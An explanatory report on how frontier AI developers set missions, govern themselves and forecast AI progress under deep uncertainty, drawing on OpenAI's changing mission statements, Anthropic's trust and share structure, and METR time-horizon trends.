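# How AI organisations plan when the future of AI is hard to predict

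## What is uncertain, and the terms needed to plan for it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions whose effects last for years, such as what research to fund, how much computing capacity to buy and what to promise about safety. Their leaders admit that they cannot predict what their systems will do, how fast the systems will improve or what the company will look like in a few years. Many of these companies therefore keep their mission fixed and treat their strategy for achieving it as provisional.

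The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and reached the general public in 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.

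All three build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Training these models and running them for users both require computing capacity, which the field calls compute. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, but it has no single accepted definition. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define the term.

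### Three things a developer does not know

The economist Frank Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that production takes time, so every producer has to estimate at the start what its operations will yield and what people will want once the goods are ready. AI developers face both problems, and they also have trouble predicting what they themselves will be doing in a few years.

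The technology itself is only partly predictable. In 2019 several of the researchers who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size and training data grow. These laws describe overall performance but don't predict which particular abilities or behaviours will appear in the next model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden changes, and that even near-future systems were very hard to predict. In 2019 the same researchers had thought that progress might stall at logical reasoning, or at handling images as well as text. By 2023 they considered both obstacles overcome. Forecasts of harm have also been wrong. OpenAI's Altman now says the company's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was misplaced, though this is the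 company's own judgement of itself. He expects the behaviour of new systems to become harder to predict as the technology advances.

Organisations also have to plan without knowing how customers, rivals and governments will respond. OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 shows how quickly customer demand can depart from a plan. Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reported that the company's annualised revenue (roughly, current sales projected over a year) rose 70% in the third quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting from unnamed sources, annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the internal outlook for the quarter. That puts the outlook at roughly $62 billion. OpenAI's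 planners had therefore already assumed that growth would slow from 70% to about 25%, and with a month to go their forecast was still far too high. The sources said customers liked GPT-6, which came out in September, but were lukewarm about its successor, GPT-6.2, which they blamed for much of the shortfall.

Rivals and governments are also hard to predict. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, but in the third Anthropic was the one that struggled. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists some of the risks the company has declared. The large cloud providers that supply its computing also compete with it, and could favour their own AI models over Claude. AI laws vary between jurisdictions, and public hostility to data centres could affect supplies of electricity and water.

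An AI organisation partly chooses what it will become, but the result is still hard to foresee. A year before its autumn surge, OpenAI was a consumer company, and prospective business clients doubted that it was serious about them. Business customers once brought in 30% of its sales and now bring in most. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported that its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that near-term revenue had replaced weekly users as the most important measure, ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027. Anthropic has changed at least as much. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but at first held back its release and used it for safety research. Four years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it took in $16.3 billion in six months,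 up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year before. Knight had noticed that learning takes time, and that both the situation and the learner change meanwhile. The people who carry out a five-year plan will therefore be running a different organisation from the one that wrote it.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Arithmetic helps a planner more with some of these unknowns than with others. Knight used the word *risk* only for cases in which the planner knows, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances. For example, suppose an AI data centre holds 100,000 processors and records show that 1% fail each year (both figures are invented). The expected number of failures is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so a stock of 1,100 spares will be enough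 in nearly every year. The planner doesn't need to know which processors will fail. But if a batch were faulty, failures would not be independent and the calculation would no longer hold.

*Uncertainty*, in Knight's sense, applies when a case is too nearly unique to belong to a group of similar cases. Whether customers would take to GPT-6.2 was uncertain in this sense. OpenAI had launched models before, but each one met different rivals, prices and expectations, so pooling those launches would not have produced a reliable failure rate. A manager could still have said "70% likely to succeed". Knight accepted that people make such estimates, and even held that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how people act on a decision taken entirely by itself. But the distinction does affect which remedies are available. A firm can insure against a risk, or hold a reserve,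 because many instances offset one another. Knight thought that even true uncertainties partly cancel out across a lifetime of decisions, except when a single decision stakes a whole fortune. An AI developer that ties most of its resources to one expansion of computing capacity comes close to that exception.

*Deep uncertainty* goes further. Writing for the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

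- the right model of how the main forces interact
- the probabilities to put into that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

One such decision is how much AI research to hand over to AI systems. One researcher expects each gain in speed to lead to another, while a colleague expects the work to stall because experiments need scarce compute. They have different models, so they will not settle the matter by refining a shared estimate. They may also disagree about how much extra danger to accept for earlier medical discoveries.

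In a 2023 essay, Anthropic said that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. If it was easy, the company's safety work would mostly speed up beneficial uses. If it was impossible, the company's job would be to prove that and help stop the development of dangerous systems. These two programmes are too different to average into one sensible plan.

A manager can always estimate a probability, however shaky, and choose the option with the best expected result, but a colleague who rejects the model behind the estimate has no reason to accept it. Lempert and colleagues therefore advised against optimising for a best guess. They looked for strategies that perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

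### Mission, strategy, plan and commitment

People in the industry use these four words loosely, but it is useful to distinguish them because bad news should affect each one differently. OpenAI is the example throughout.

OpenAI's *mission*, the purpose it says it exists to serve, is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. A mission is not a forecast. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it could not assure them of achieving its own, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's *strategy*, its current choice of means, includes iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable systems and using what it learns from each to decide about the next. A *plan* says who will do what by when, and with what expected result. Examples are the revenue outlook for the fourth quarter and the product schedules that Brockman wants staff to draw up for six months ahead instead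 of two years. A *commitment* is a promise to someone else that is hard to withdraw, such as OpenAI's contracts for computing capacity through the end of the decade.

If revenue falls 20% short of its target, the plan has to change at once. OpenAI was soon preparing both models for new markets, such as cybersecurity, and a wider rollout of advertising. The strategy of releasing systems step by step can stand, because a missed sales target is not evidence against it, though a release that did serious and irreversible damage would be. The commitments still fall due, and the mission should not change.

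Anthropic's researchers took a similar view in 2023, calling their plans "short-term bets" that they were prepared to change as they learned more. That approach works for a research programme but not for a contract.

These terms can overlap in practice. Brockman's new "north star" is time-discounted revenue, which values a dollar earned soon more than a dollar earned later. He presented revenue as a means of paying for the research and compute that make AI cheaper for everyone, and he told staff to resist any commercial pressure that interferes with the mission. Whether revenue remains a means will depend on what OpenAI does when revenue and the mission conflict.

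### Why planning is harder for AI developers

Many industries have fickle customers and long lead times (the delay between a decision and its effect). AI developers face some further difficulties.

AI developers help to cause the progress they forecast. The scaling laws implied that a much larger model would be a much better one. Partly because of that result, the researchers who found them led the training of GPT-3, a large language model whose performance matched the forecast. A developer that predicts rapid progress raises money on the prediction and spends it on compute, which brings the progress nearer. Rivals see the same trend and do the same. A forecast of AI progress is therefore partly a forecast of spending, and it can fail because investors lose confidence as well as because research yields less than expected. Chip makers were in a similar loop for decades under Moore's law.

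AI is now used in AI research, so the speed of future work depends on tools that do not exist yet, and past progress is a weaker guide to it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its filing that, because its models contribute to its own research, AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Companies list risk factors as a legal precaution, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic is planning around a process that it believes it cannot forgo, even though it cannot predict how fast that process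 will go.

Finally, a model generation lasts months, while a data centre takes one to two years to obtain and the contracts behind it can run for a decade. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that "two years is an eternity in AI". The timeline below shows the autumn's product news alongside the contract dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Date | Models and plans | Computing capacity |
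|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | | Anthropic's spending agreement with Amazon begins |
| September 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 | |
| By early December 2026 | GPT-6.2 is out; Brockman asks for six-month plans | Anthropic expects the last of the capacity it is renting from SpaceX |
| June 2027 | A six-month plan from December 2026 runs out | |
| December 2027 to December 2028 | Two to four such plans have run out | A data centre arrives, if a developer ordered it in December 2026 |
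| 2029 | | Anthropic's SpaceX terms end |
| End of the decade | | OpenAI's present computing commitments run to about here |
| April 2036 | Nearly nineteen such plans have run out | Anthropic's Amazon agreement ends |

Companies order data centres before anyone has designed the models that will run in them or shown those models to customers. The costs are largely fixed, but Anthropic's revenue, for example, rises and falls with use, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. The planning horizon has to fit the lead time of the decision. Planning six months ahead is reasonable for products, but a company that planned everything this way would never order a data centre. Brockman himself made an exception for long-term bets such as drug development.

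Planning therefore starts with the organisation's mission, which should change least. The organisation then forecasts what it can about AI progress. Where one forecast is not enough, it writes scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, and looks for a strategy that does acceptably in several of them. Once it has a strategy, it can decide how much compute to buy before it knows the demand. Its releases then provide evidence and reasons to change course. Some dangers are too serious to discover through a release, so the organisation promises in advance what it will do if a model reaches a stated capability. It also has to review the whole plan at intervals and check whether a change of strategy was a response to new evidence or quietly changed the mission.

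## Setting a mission that can outlast the strategy

An organisation that expects to change its plans needs a fixed mission to rule out some strategies, including profitable ones, and to help people coordinate after a plan lapses. Two OpenAI teams that rarely speak can still make compatible choices between one six-month product schedule and the next if they agree on what the products are for. Donors, recruits and regulators also decide whether to trust a young company partly by its stated mission, and they can later hold the company to it.

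### Ends, means and the cost of precision

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney separated fundamental objectives, which people value for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which they value because they lead to something else. To tell them apart, he asks why each objective matters. OpenAI, for example, wants more compute to train better models, and it wants better models to sell useful services and get closer to AGI. It wants AGI because, in the company's view, AGI could benefit all of humanity. There is no further reason behind that one, so benefiting humanity is the fundamental objective and the rest are means. An organisation that writes a means into its mission will have to amend the mission when the means stops working.

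The trouble is that fundamental objectives exclude very little. A company can defend almost any product as good for humanity.

An AI lab can't easily have a mission that both constrains its strategy and will probably last. Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a new lab lists 20 strategies it might follow over the next five years. A narrow mission, to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), excludes 18 of them, while a broad mission, to benefit humanity, excludes two. Suppose also that each year brings a 20% chance of events that make the narrow mission unworkable, but only a 2% chance for the broad one. The narrow mission then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five years, and the broad one a 90% chance (0.98⁵).

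Safe Superintelligence is close to the narrow case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started the company with two colleagues in 2024 and made safe superintelligence its only goal and its only product. The company planned to sell nothing in the meantime, which would keep it out of day-to-day commercial competition. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever still saw merit in that plan but said he might change it, because superintelligence could take a long time to arrive and because he saw value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see its effects. By Keeney's test, he could abandon the plan without changing the mission, since releasing nothing was only a means to safety, though it was also the one part of the company's purpose that an outsider could check.

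A lab can try to avoid the trade-off by keeping its goal broad and adding a few specific prohibitions, as OpenAI did in 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

That year OpenAI published a Charter, which stated the mission the company still has and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them. OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and declared that its primary duty was to humanity.

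OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

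The trigger is less exact than it looks. Suppose three forecasters at OpenAI put a rival's chance of reaching AGI within two years at 30%, 55% and 60%. OpenAI should keep competing if it uses the mean, 48%, but stop and help the rival if it uses the median, 55%. The Charter does not specify who would choose between them, or who would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough. OpenAI would also have to estimate the progress of a competitor that had good reason to keep its research secret. Even so, the promise ruled out a recognisable course of action, and critics could ask whether OpenAI was keeping that promise.

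OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the promise as a safeguard, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. The cap was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

### How the legal structure changed

The cap dated from when OpenAI first changed its legal form, which the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim recounts in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026). OpenAI started as a nonprofit that intended to publish its findings and charge no royalties. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models required. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, capped at $100 billion, or 100 times its investment. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it could not steer the subsidiary.

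By late 2024 OpenAI needed investors who would not accept those terms. It raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and split in two. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, put the Foundation's stake in the business at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%.

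Gioino also wrote that the Foundation had given up 74% of its control, but that figure refers to share ownership. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation still controls the company. How much this control matters depends on the people who exercise it. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' review of the agreement after one year, pointed out that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to add one director who served only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of 11. The other nine have to put the mission first as Foundation directors and weigh investors' interests as company directors.

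The critics, who are campaigning against OpenAI, concluded that it had met the minimum requirement but not the intent behind it. A director with two roles may still put the mission first. But two directors cannot outvote nine, and the law gives them little help. It permits the directors of a public benefit corporation to put the mission ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. According to Ebrahim, the board decides for itself how to weigh the interests it has to balance, and which benefits and harms to report.

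### The mission on the tax forms

As a tax-exempt nonprofit, OpenAI also had to describe its mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The software developer Simon Willison collected these descriptions for the tax years 2016 to 2024. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) noted that the wording has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. The nine filings contain six different wordings, so the wording changed five times, not the six reported in Gioino's headline.

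In the form for 2018, OpenAI dropped its wish to share its plans and capabilities openly. It made only small edits for 2020. For 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" for 2022. For 2024 it cut almost everything, leaving one sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cut removed every reference to safety, as well as the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had survived all the earlier edits.

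The form covers the tax year 2024 but came out in November 2025, a month after the restructuring, and Ebrahim and Gioino wrote about it in February 2026. Among the earlier forms, only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely", although Gioino reported that it had been in all of them. All the earlier forms did mention safe AI technology.

The one remaining sentence is the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter, without its definition of AGI or the line after it about building "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI had been using the same broad mission in public for years, but its tax form no longer contained anything more specific.

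### Adaptability as a principle

In April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. On adaptability, he argued that an organisation facing a very unpredictable future must be ready to update its positions as it learns. He promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. For example, he could imagine periods when the company would have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient.

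Principles that a company may revise openly are an honest response to deep uncertainty, and they fit iterative deployment. But they rule out only secret changes, so their value depends on how much the company discloses.

The new principles are an early test of Altman's promise of openness about changes. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, compared them with the 2018 Charter and found that they no longer include the promise to step aside for a safer rival. Altman did not mention the Charter or explain why the promise was gone. His promise of openness may apply only to later changes, but this was the obvious occasion to start. The closest replacement is his statement that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He did not say what would trigger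 this, and he did not promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

OpenAI could have defended the omission. The Charter's promise assumes that one project will reach AGI first and that others should help it. Altman now thinks that lead would be dangerous for anyone to hold. In a blog post that Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If he is right, helping one laboratory win could concentrate power in a way that OpenAI also opposed in the Charter.

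It is unclear whether the Charter still guides OpenAI's decisions. It was still on the company's website on 24 June 2026, and the April principles do not repeal it. But earlier in June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work, so the Charter probably no longer directs the company's decisions.

The table compares what each text rules out.

| Text | What it rules out | Strength of the wording |
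|---|---|---|
| Tax forms for 2016 and 2017 | Letting a need for profit constrain the work; keeping plans and capabilities secret | Statements of aims |
| Tax forms for 2018 to 2020 | Letting a need for profit constrain the work | Statement of aims |
| Charter, 2018 | Racing a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI; enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Explicit commitments, with a vague trigger |
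| Tax forms for 2021 to 2023 | Letting a need for profit constrain the work; deploying unsafe AI | Statement of aims |
| Tax form for 2024 | AGI that benefits only some people | One general sentence |
| Principles, April 2026 | Changing the principles without disclosing it; leaving key decisions about AI to AI laboratories alone | Promises, with room for trade-offs |

### The charge of mission drift

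Mission drift is a gradual change in the purpose an organisation serves, whether or not its stated mission changes. Ebrahim accuses OpenAI of mission drift, arguing that its changes signal a higher priority for profits than for the safety of its products. He adds that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither's mission mentions it.

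Gioino quotes OpenAI's reply that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission but still planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. On its website, the company continues to describe safety as part of the mission.

Keeney's distinction settles part of this dispute. Open publication was a means, and OpenAI had already warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce it. The nonprofit form was also a means, at least on OpenAI's account. Safety is harder to classify. If AGI must be safe to benefit everyone, the mission already implies safety, and OpenAI lost nothing by deleting the word. But a director who wants to delay a profitable release can appeal to an explicit duty of safety more easily than to an implied one.

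The wording of a tax form is weak evidence of drift by itself, especially when the company had used the same sentence since 2018. The overall direction of the changes is stronger evidence. OpenAI's current forms and principles no longer include the phrase about financial return, the profit cap or the promise to stop competing, all of which limited what it could do for money or speed. OpenAI did accept new conditions in its agreement with California, but the critics' review suggests that it has met them narrowly. This pattern is consistent with drift, but also with OpenAI's own explanation that the mission needed far more capital than its founders had expected.

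Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely nonprofit and that advanced AI needed vast funding.

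Musk lost on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk called the finding a technicality and said he would appeal. His AI company, xAI, has a separate appeal in progress against OpenAI over trade secrets.

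The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk also had interests of his own in the dispute. He runs a competitor, and in 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making it part of his car company, Tesla. Still, the case shows why it can be hard to use the courts against mission drift. When an organisation changes in small steps, the early ones may seem too minor to sue over, and by the time the direction is obvious, the deadline for suing may have passed.

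### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has relied less on detailed promises in its mission and more on deciding who votes. Critics can appeal to the word "responsible" in its public benefit purpose, but the purpose does not forbid any specific act. Unlike OpenAI's mission, which does not require OpenAI to build anything, Anthropic's purpose also includes a means, the development of advanced AI. That could become awkward if Anthropic ever concluded that nobody can make such systems safe, a possibility it allowed for in 2023.

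Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

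When the Trust was new, observers doubted that it had much power. Lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. They added that Anthropic regarded the Trust as a modest experiment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

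The prospectus of October 2026 clarified some of this and described another centre of power. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a company, the Founder LLC, that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, which together carry 49.9% of the votes by the calculation in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each continuing founder has one vote in the Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of them directs the share, so four people can decide the outcome.

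Suppose investors want Anthropic to release a profitable model that its managers consider unsafe. Even if every other shareholder voted for the investors' board candidates, the founders could defeat them by 50.1% to 49.9%. Even winning would give the investors only three of the seven seats. Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the short or long term.

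Now suppose the founders want to release the model and the trustees object. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, and would have to install directors willing to do it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The structure therefore protects the mission much better from investors than from the founders, and how well it works depends on the founders' judgement.

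Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. An outsider would then need several elections to replace the directors the Trust does not choose. If someone with no loyalty to the mission acquired the Trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic in practice after enough founders have left.

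Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) described as the biggest initial public offering ever. That day Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped a formal pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so readers have some reason to wait for evidence. The share classes can keep investors from outvoting him, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers. The Tech Portal put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments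 at the end of September, before the offering, so it could afford a short delay. A long delay would test the founders' willingness to put the mission first, because the company would have to pay for computing capacity without the revenue it had expected from it.

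## Forecasting AI progress for use in a plan

Anthropic had to rely on a forecast of AI progress when it committed to that computing capacity, as any developer does when its decisions take a year or more to have an effect. Forecasters can extend a measured trend, ask experts, or build a model of how AI research speeds up. These methods currently give dates for roughly human-level AI decades apart.

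### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

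The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the model's odds of success double each time the task length halves, from even at 16 hours to two to one at eight and four to one, or 80%, at four. A manager who needs reliable work should therefore plan around the four-hour figure.

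Even then, a model with a four-hour horizon may not be able to do everything an experienced employee does in four hours, because METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project and so work more slowly than regular staff. Success also depends on more than a task's length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

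*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. A forecaster has to decide which of these growth rates will continue.

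Suppose a planner starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in February 2026, and wants a figure for two years later. If H₀ is the starting horizon, t the number of days ahead and D the doubling time in days, the projected horizon is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

The table uses t = 730 and METR's unrounded doubling times of 88.6, 130.8 and 196.5 days.

| Trend that continues | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
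|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 (89 days) | 8.2 | about 3,600 hours | 90 |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 5.6 | about 575 hours | 14 |
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 3.7 | about 158 hours | 4 |

The growth rate alone makes a 23-fold difference to the forecast task length. At the slow rate, models in early 2028 would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. At the fast rate, they would have the same chance with a task that takes a person nearly two years.

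These figures are illustrative. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because this set of tasks contains too few that the best models fail, and all three results are far above 16 hours. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the doubling times published in January are probably a little too short. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Growing 5 hours at the slow rate gives 66 hours in 2028, and growing 66 hours at the fast rate gives about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work. Both extremes are unlikely, but METR's data don't exclude either.

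### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. However, METR's human testers may have been more skilled on the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

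The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5 can complete rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Those revisions helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the others.

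A doubling may also be easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. But growth was also fast above that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. Two noisy measurements can't establish the rate, but they suggest that the recent speed-up is at least partly real.

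The fast pace could still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a low base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of all compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the post forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

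The research organisation Epoch AI measures a different trend with its Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests by estimating how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch can add harder tests when older ones become too easy. However, a point on the index doesn't correspond to any everyday unit. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI calculates 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

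Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, and 16.4 points would mean one every 111 days. These figures support METR's middle estimate over its fastest, but only weakly, because the rule came from models that METR had measured.

### From test tasks to real work

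All these numbers measure performance on tests. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its human testers too few and unrepresentative, for the graph to be much use in judging performance on real jobs. METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other people, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes, and that models do worse on messier work.

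Developers have recently published evidence from inside their own companies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its coding agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

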